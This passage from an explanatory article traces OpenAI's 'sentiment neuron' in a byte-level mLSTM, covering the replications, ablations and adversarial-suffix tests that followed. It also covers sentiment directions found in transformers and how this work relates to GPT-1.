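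The gap of only 0.58 points shows that the other 4,095 units add little once a linear probe has the sentiment unit. OpenAI's researchers infer that this one unit holds almost all the information about sentiment that the model retains, but the scores do not establish that. The gap would also be small if many of the other units repeated the same information, and a linear probe would miss anything that the model stores in a more complicated form.

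The unit's accuracy of 92.30% on this dataset is only slightly higher than the 91.87% scored by an earlier, simpler classifier that counts words and sequences of up to three words. That classifier learned from labelled reviews, though, whereas the unit formed without labels. The researchers needed labels only to find the unit and set the threshold.

The unit's value changes as the model reads, and Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of the local sentiment. They coloured the text of six reviews by the unit's value at each character. The six were drawn at random from 100 "high contrast" reviews, so they are probably clearer examples than most. OpenAI adds that words such as "best" and "horrendous" cause large shifts, and that the value also moves at the ends of phrases and sentences. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value falls after "lost"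 and falls further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no sentiment, so the unit responds to more than individual emotional words.

The sentiment unit is unlikely to have been a lucky result of one training run, because a second model also developed one. A later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, submitted to the ICLR 2018 conference, describes this model, which had the same settings except for how it parameterised its weights. Its best single unit, chosen on validation data, scored 92.42% on IMDB. Because both networks were mLSTMs trained on the same reviews, this result supports much less strongly the blog post's view that the phenomenon is "a general property of certain large neural networks".

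### Fixing the unit while the model writes

A unit can track sentiment closely without affecting the model's output. To test whether this one does, Radford and colleagues had the model generate reviews while they held the unit's hidden-state value at +1 or −1. The model generates text by choosing a byte according to its predicted probabilities, reading that byte as its next input, and repeating. At each step, they overwrote this unit's value and left the other 4,095 alone. Normally, the unit can approach +1 and −1 but never reach them.

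The paper prints five samples for each setting of the unit and describes them as random. One sample at +1 begins "Best hammock ever!", while one at −1 complains of a blank package and calls it "A waste of time and money." But three of the five samples at −1 open with praise, such as "Great little item", before turning to complaints.

Radford and colleagues give no success rate and no samples from the unaltered model. Without those samples for comparison, the positive samples are weak evidence, because the training data has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews, so the model would presumably write mostly positive reviews anyway. The negative samples are stronger evidence, since complaints should be rarer by default. The unit probably does influence the text, but without a success rate we can't tell how reliably.

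The ICLR version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* says that the negative samples sometimes contain positive sentences, and suggests that the surplus of five-star reviews may be the reason. Its main text also changes "a strong effect" on the model's behaviour to "a noticeable effect". OpenAI released the trained weights, but *Code for Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* supports only feature extraction and a sentiment demonstration, not the generation experiment.

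### Where the representation falls short

On Yelp's dataset of 598,000 reviews, the probe's accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Using ten thousand times as many added little more than one percentage point. With the full dataset, the probe reached 95.22%, compared with 95.64% for a linear classifier that used the 500,000 most frequent sequences of up to five words. One would expect this if the probe relies mainly on a single unit, because a few labels are enough to set a threshold and more can improve it only slightly.

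Radford and colleagues offer three reasons for the plateau. Yelp reviews are about businesses, where hospitality, location and atmosphere matter, and product reviews give a model little training on these. A linear classifier on fixed features also eventually stops improving, while a network trained for the task can keep learning from more labels. Third, they think a byte-level model focuses on the last few sentences of a long document instead of the whole, and OpenAI suspects that the network has trouble retaining information over hundreds or thousands of steps. This is consistent with the unit's running estimate of sentiment, since the probe uses only the final state. If a reviewer praises a restaurant for three paragraphs and ends with a complaint about parking, the final value may mostly reflect the complaint.

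The model did worst on SICK, a test of how closely two sentences are related in meaning. Its predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.792, compared with 0.858 for skip-thought vectors and 0.868 for a supervised network. The SICK sentences come from descriptions of images and videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", and have little in common with product reviews. The model was more competitive on a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, scoring 75.0% accuracy, against 73.0% for skip-thought vectors and 77.4% for the best method listed.

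These weaknesses support the original suspicion that models do worse on text unlike their training data. Skip-thought vectors, trained on books, did worse on reviews, and the review model did worse on captions. Radford and colleagues propose training on a wider mix of text to get a representation that works for more tasks.

### Why sentiment, and why in one unit

Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the model represents sentiment so cleanly. They first suggest that sentiment helps predict the text. Suppose a sentence in a review could end equally well with "happy" or "disappointed". A network that doesn't track the review's sentiment needs 1 bit on average to encode the word. If tracking sentiment lets a network predict the word with 90% confidence, and it is right 90% of the time, it needs only about 0.47 bits. Similar savings recur throughout a review, so training rewards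 a network for tracking sentiment.

Karpathy, Johnson and Li had already found units of this kind in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015). They trained ordinary LSTMs on the characters of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured the text according to the values of individual cells. One cell started high at the beginning of each line and fell slowly until the next line break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. Training traced errors back through only 100 characters, but the quotation cell kept working in a quotation of about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on short passages and then generalise to longer ones.

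They also compared the LSTM with a model that predicts each character from the previous 20. The LSTM did much better on line breaks in the novel and brackets in the code, which a line counter or a bracket detector would help to predict. The evidence that the network used those cells is circumstantial, because the researchers did not change any cell's value to see what happened. Radford and colleagues describe their own unit as "just a scaled up example of the same phenomena". Sentiment is harder to track, though, since it has no fixed opening and closing marks.

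A network would store sentiment because it is useful. To explain why it would use one unit instead of spreading the information over hundreds, Radford and colleagues point to the LSTM's gates, which act on each cell separately. The network has to keep only one forget gate open to preserve a value in one cell, but it has to coordinate a hundred gates to preserve a pattern across a hundred cells. The mLSTM updates its cells in the same way as the LSTM, so on this account an ordinary LSTM should form such units too, as the networks of Karpathy and colleagues did.

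Gates are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Radford and colleagues mention that word2vec, a method without gates that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers, also produces small groups of dimensions strongly linked to specific tasks. Training a network without gates on the reviews would have been a more direct test, but they did not do this.

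## Replications, ablations and later language models

In *Large Scale Language Modeling* (2018), Puri, Kirby and colleagues at NVIDIA repeated OpenAI's experiment and cut the training time from a month to about four hours. They trained an mLSTM with the same 4,096 units on the same Amazon reviews, but spread the work over 128 graphics processors and did most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. Each processor handled 256 sequences at a time, so each weight update used 32,768 sequences instead of OpenAI's 128.

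With batches this large, one pass over the data gives fewer than 5,000 updates, compared with about a million in the original run. The usual remedy is to increase the step size in proportion to the batch size or its square root, but both rules made training diverge at the two largest batch sizes. Puri and colleagues instead used the same starting step size for every batch size and trained for up to three passes. The four-hour model scored 1.132 bits per character, slightly worse than OpenAI's 1.12. A probe on its units classified 90.1% of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and 90.4% of the IMDB reviews correctly, about two points below the original on each.

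### Better prediction and better sentiment classification

If Sutskever was right about why prediction should work, models that predict reviews better should also represent sentiment better. The scores Puri and colleagues published for both their good and bad runs allow a rough test of this, though that was not their aim.

| Training run | Bits per character | Stanford accuracy (%) | IMDB accuracy (%) |
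|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 8,192, steps too large | 1.476 | 65.4 | 67.3 |
| Batch of 32,768, steps too small | 1.380 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| Batch of 16,384, steps too small | 1.254 | 85.1 | 86.4 |
| Batch of 32,768, one pass | 1.218 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Batch of 32,768, three passes | 1.132 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| Batch of 4,096, 2.7 passes | 1.090 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Larger model, 8,192 units | 1.038 | 93.8 | not given |

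Over this wide range, the two abilities clearly improve together, but the relationship is much weaker among similar runs. Nine of the 4,096-unit runs scored between 1.09 and 1.12 bits per character, and their accuracy on the Stanford task ranged from 89.0% to 91.5%. Of these nine, the run that predicted text best reached 90.6%, below both a run at 1.108 and OpenAI's original at 1.12. One percentage point is about 18 of the 1,821 test sentences, so much of this variation may be noise.

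The best and worst results in the table are also hard to interpret. The worst runs are badly trained networks, which would probably do worse at almost anything. The best model has about 360 million weights, four times as many as the others, and gives the probe twice as many values. Either difference, rather than better prediction, could explain its accuracy. Because every score comes from a probe on all the units, the table can't show whether better prediction concentrates sentiment in one unit.

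In OpenAI's *Block Sparse GPU Kernels* (December 2017), Scott Gray, Radford and Durk Kingma presented another way to widen the network. They fixed many blocks of the weight matrices at zero and wrote software that skips those blocks. This let them train LSTMs with almost 20,000 hidden units, about five times as many as an ordinary network with a similar number of weights. They arranged the remaining connections so that information could still travel between any two units in a few steps.

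At about 100 million weights each, the sparse network scored 1.048 bits per character and the dense one 1.059. The sparse network also did better on every sentiment dataset tested. Its error on IMDB was 5.01%, compared with 5.91% for the previous record and 7.12% for OpenAI's first model. Since prediction improved by only 0.011 bits per character, the extra width may have improved the probe's results more than the better predictions did.

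### Removing the sentiment unit from the classifier

OpenAI had said that the sentiment unit contains "almost all of the sentiment signal". Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest of Kira Systems tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), using both OpenAI's released weights and a copy of the model they trained themselves. The copy also had a strongly predictive unit, but with the opposite sign, so high values meant negative reviews. NVIDIA's replication had the same reversal. The sign is arbitrary, because a network can flip a unit's sign and compensate in the weights applied to its output.

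They then fitted classifiers to all 4,096 values from OpenAI's model, to every value except the sentiment unit's, and to the sentiment unit's value alone.

| Values given to the classifier | Stanford (%) | MR (%) | CR (%) | IMDB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

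Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and accuracy on the Stanford task rose slightly. On all four datasets, the unit alone was less accurate than the other 4,095 units together. On the Stanford task, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy, the unit alone achieved 92% of the full classifier's advantage over chance.

The unit can therefore be nearly sufficient without being necessary. OpenAI was right that it contains most of the sentiment information a linear classifier can use, but the remaining units also contain most of that information, and the L1 penalty had hidden this redundancy.

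To see how widely the information was spread across units, Donnelly and Roegiest trained 1,000 more classifiers, each on 100 units picked at random. Most scored higher than the sentiment unit, which fell in the lower tail of the distribution. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment unit, so that unit can't explain why most of the classifiers did better. The comparison is somewhat uneven because a classifier with 100 values can combine many weak clues. But Donnelly and Roegiest also tested each unit individually and found others that performed comparably to the sentiment unit.

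They also removed units one at a time, retraining the classifier after each removal. Removing one unit that was barely better than chance by itself helped most, raising accuracy on the Stanford task to 92.15%. Removing several such units together gave no substantial further gain. The small improvement from removing the sentiment unit is therefore weak evidence that the sentiment unit does any harm.

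### One misleading word

Donnelly and Roegiest suspected that the last few words of a text had too much influence on the classifier, so they added "Wonderful" to the end of every test review. Accuracy on the Stanford task fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, about what a classifier would score by calling nearly every review positive. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16%. These figures are for the classifier that uses all the units, so the weakness isn't specific to the sentiment unit.

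Long reviews were less affected. Adding one "Wonderful" to IMDB reviews lowered accuracy by only about a point, to 91.16%, but adding ten lowered it to 50.30%. IMDB reviews are about ten times as long as the others, so ten added words make up a similar share of the text as one word does in a shorter review.

Averaging each unit's value over the whole text nearly removed the problem. A classifier trained on the averages scored 89.13% on the Stanford task with "Wonderful" added, and 89.73% on IMDB with ten added words. But without added words, the averages did worse than the final state on the three sets of short texts. On IMDB, a classifier using both the averages and the final state scored 93.86%, better than with either alone.

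These results fit the description of the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment. The network needs information about the passage's current sentiment to predict the next byte, because a review that has just turned enthusiastic may well stay enthusiastic.

### What the ablation left running

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs but not from the network itself. The network still computed the unit's value at every byte, and that value could affect all the other units at the next step through the hidden state. Some of the sentiment information they found in the other units may therefore have come from the sentiment unit.

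To test the unit's role inside the network, one could hold its value at zero while the network reads, then measure how much the predictions worsen and whether a new probe can still find sentiment. In the closest experiment, Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at +1 or −1 and had the model write reviews. The ablation does not contradict that experiment, because a unit may influence what the model writes even when a classifier can do without it.

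### Other recurrent networks

The mLSTM architecture also produced an interpretable unit when trained on proteins instead of text. For UniRep, a 2019 protein model, Ethan Alley and colleagues trained an mLSTM with 1,900 units to predict the next amino acid in about 24 million protein sequences. One unit distinguished helices from sheets, two common structures in folded proteins, although the training data did not include protein shapes.

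The best evidence on other recurrent architectures concerns networks that learned sentiment from labels. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of network, including LSTMs and plain recurrent networks, on three sets of reviews. The individual units of an LSTM looked impossible to interpret, but two or three combinations of units accounted for about 90% of the variation in its state.

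To find out how the networks worked, the researchers looked for fixed points, which are states that barely change when the network receives an input of zero. The fixed points lay roughly along a line. A positive word pushed the state towards one end, a negative word pushed it towards the other, and a neutral word left it nearly where it was, so the state's position along the line kept a running total of sentiment. Physicists and neuroscientists call such a line of fixed points a line attractor.

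Near a fixed point, a linear formula approximates the network:

```
Δh_t = J_rec Δh_{t-1} + J_inp x_t
```

Here Δh is the distance from the fixed point, J_rec describes how that distance carries over to the next step, and J_inp describes the effect of the current word. Along an eigenvector of J_rec with eigenvalue λ, a word's effect is multiplied by λ at every step, so it decays with a time constant of 1/|ln|λ|| words. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest-decaying eigenvector had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. Over an average review of about 175 words, the slowest keeps about 84% of a word's effect, while one with a time constant of 100 keeps about 17%.

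Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the networks mostly count positive and negative words. A classifier that ignores word order scored 93.37% on Yelp, close to the LSTM's 95.05%, and did better than the LSTM on IMDB. The linear account is incomplete because its small errors add up over a document and it doesn't explain how a network handles "not bad".

None of these networks was an mLSTM, and all were trained directly on sentiment. Unlike a next-byte predictor, a network that must classify a whole review has a reason to weigh the first paragraph as heavily as the last. The study still shows that a recurrent network can track sentiment along one line in its hidden-state space without devoting a single unit to it.

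### Directions, units and superposition

A unit is one coordinate of the network's state h. A direction d can combine many coordinates, and the state's value along it is the dot product d · h. With d = (0.6, 0.8), the state (3, 4) has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The sentiment unit is the special case in which d has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else.

An LSTM's gates act on each cell separately, which gives the individual coordinates a special status. A transformer passes most of its information through the residual stream, a vector to which each layer adds its results. The layers read and write this vector through full matrices, so there is little reason for a feature to line up with one coordinate.

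Superposition makes units that respond to a single feature even rarer. A network may need to represent more features than it has coordinates, and it can do so if few features are active at once. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, with strength 1, reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, which a threshold at zero removes. However, each of the plane's two coordinates responds to more than one feature.

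In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that accounted for most of their strongest responses. The true share of understandable neurons is probably higher, because people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

### A sentiment direction in transformers

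In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction, rather than a single unit, in two families of transformers, GPT-2 and Pythia. They wrote simple film reviews with positive or negative adjectives and recorded the residual stream at each adjective. They computed one direction by subtracting the average state for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. In the smallest GPT-2, this method and four others gave similar directions, which were spread over many coordinates.

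The direction also affected the models' answers. The researchers swapped the values along it between positive and negative sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. With the best direction, this flipped a Pythia model's answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. The best direction came from a method that searches for the greatest effect on the output, which risks overfitting. Directions found by simpler methods flipped 12% to 17% of answers.

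For a larger Pythia model, Tigges and colleagues removed the direction altogether. In its simplest form, this operation subtracts the state's component along d, a vector of length 1:

```
h ← h − (d · h) d
```

Removing the sentiment direction from every word at every layer reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 62%. Accuracy started at 100% because the test used only sentences that the model had classified correctly. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

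This experiment tested something different from Donnelly and Roegiest's, so both results can hold even though they look opposite. Tigges and colleagues intervened while the model was running, so it could not adapt, whereas Donnelly and Roegiest left the network unchanged and trained a new classifier, which could learn to use whatever information remained. A new classifier might well recover some sentiment from the altered transformer too. The 24% of above-chance accuracy that survived suggests that the direction was not the model's only source of sentiment information.

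Much of the sentiment information was at commas, which have no sentiment of their own. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half the total loss. Tigges and colleagues think the model gathers the sentiment of a phrase there for later use. OpenAI had noticed something similar in the mLSTM, whose sentiment unit shifted at the ends of phrases and sentences.

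Tigges and colleagues leave open whether models represent sentiment along one direction or several related ones that their method combined. Either way, their results support a weaker version of OpenAI's finding, that language models learn a simple representation of sentiment from predicting text, though not necessarily in a single unit.

### The link to GPT-1

People who worked at OpenAI have described the sentiment unit as a step towards the GPT models. In March 2023, Sutskever told Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, that it "was the precursor to GPT-1" and had strongly influenced OpenAI's thinking. He says in the transcript, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) and Jensen Huang (NVIDIA CEO)* (2023), that in 2016 it was harder to see why anyone should train a network to predict text than to find the text. The sentiment result gave a reason to do so. He credits Radford with many of the advances, and says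 that when the transformer came out, OpenAI's researchers immediately saw that it was what they needed.

Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, gave a similar account that month. According to IoT World Today's *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (2023), he said that Radford was working on chatbots in 2016 and that his colleagues let him do as he liked while they pursued "serious projects". The result with the Amazon reviews came after that.

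The recollections differ on whether OpenAI believed in scale from the start. Sutskever told Huang that it did, and that it had to work out what to use larger models for. TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025) summarises a later interview in which Brockman also starts the story with the sentiment unit, but describes scale as something that turned out to work, not a theory held in advance. The summary gives the wrong year for GPT-3, so its wording deserves little weight. Both men were looking back after the GPT models had succeeded, when it was easy to remember an early experiment that pointed the right way as decisive.

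Documents from the time show a connection between the sentiment neuron and GPT-1 but give less evidence of influence. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced GPT-1. Radford and Sutskever co-authored both this paper and the sentiment paper. The GPT-1 paper does not cite the sentiment paper, although it does cite the block-sparse LSTM report. It names as its closest predecessors two other projects that trained a language model and then adjusted it for a task.

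OpenAI adopted that second step for GPT-1, training all the network's weights further on each task's labels rather than freezing them and training a probe, as the sentiment work had done. GPT-1 was a 12-layer transformer pretrained on over 7,000 unpublished books, chosen because they contain long continuous passages.

GPT-1 scored 91.3% on the Stanford sentiment task, below the 93.2% its paper lists for the sparse mLSTM, which had the advantage of training on reviews. GPT-1's strength was its range. It set new records on 9 of the 12 datasets in the study, including tests of reasoning and question answering.

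Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues also applied the same procedure to an ordinary LSTM with 2,048 units. It averaged 69.1 over the test tasks, compared with 74.7 for the transformer. Sentiment was one of the tasks on which the choice of architecture mattered least, with the LSTM scoring 90.5% and the transformer 91.3%. On judging whether sentences are grammatical, the LSTM scored 30.3 and the transformer 45.4.

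The GPT-1 paper continues the sentiment work most clearly in a test that used no labelled training. The researchers added the word "very" to the end of a review and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next. Performance on this and similar tests rose steadily as the model learned to predict text. They hypothesized that a language model learns such tasks because they improve its predictions, which is also how the 2017 paper had explained the sentiment unit. With GPT-1, however, they could get the answer from the model's predictions without finding a unit that represented it.
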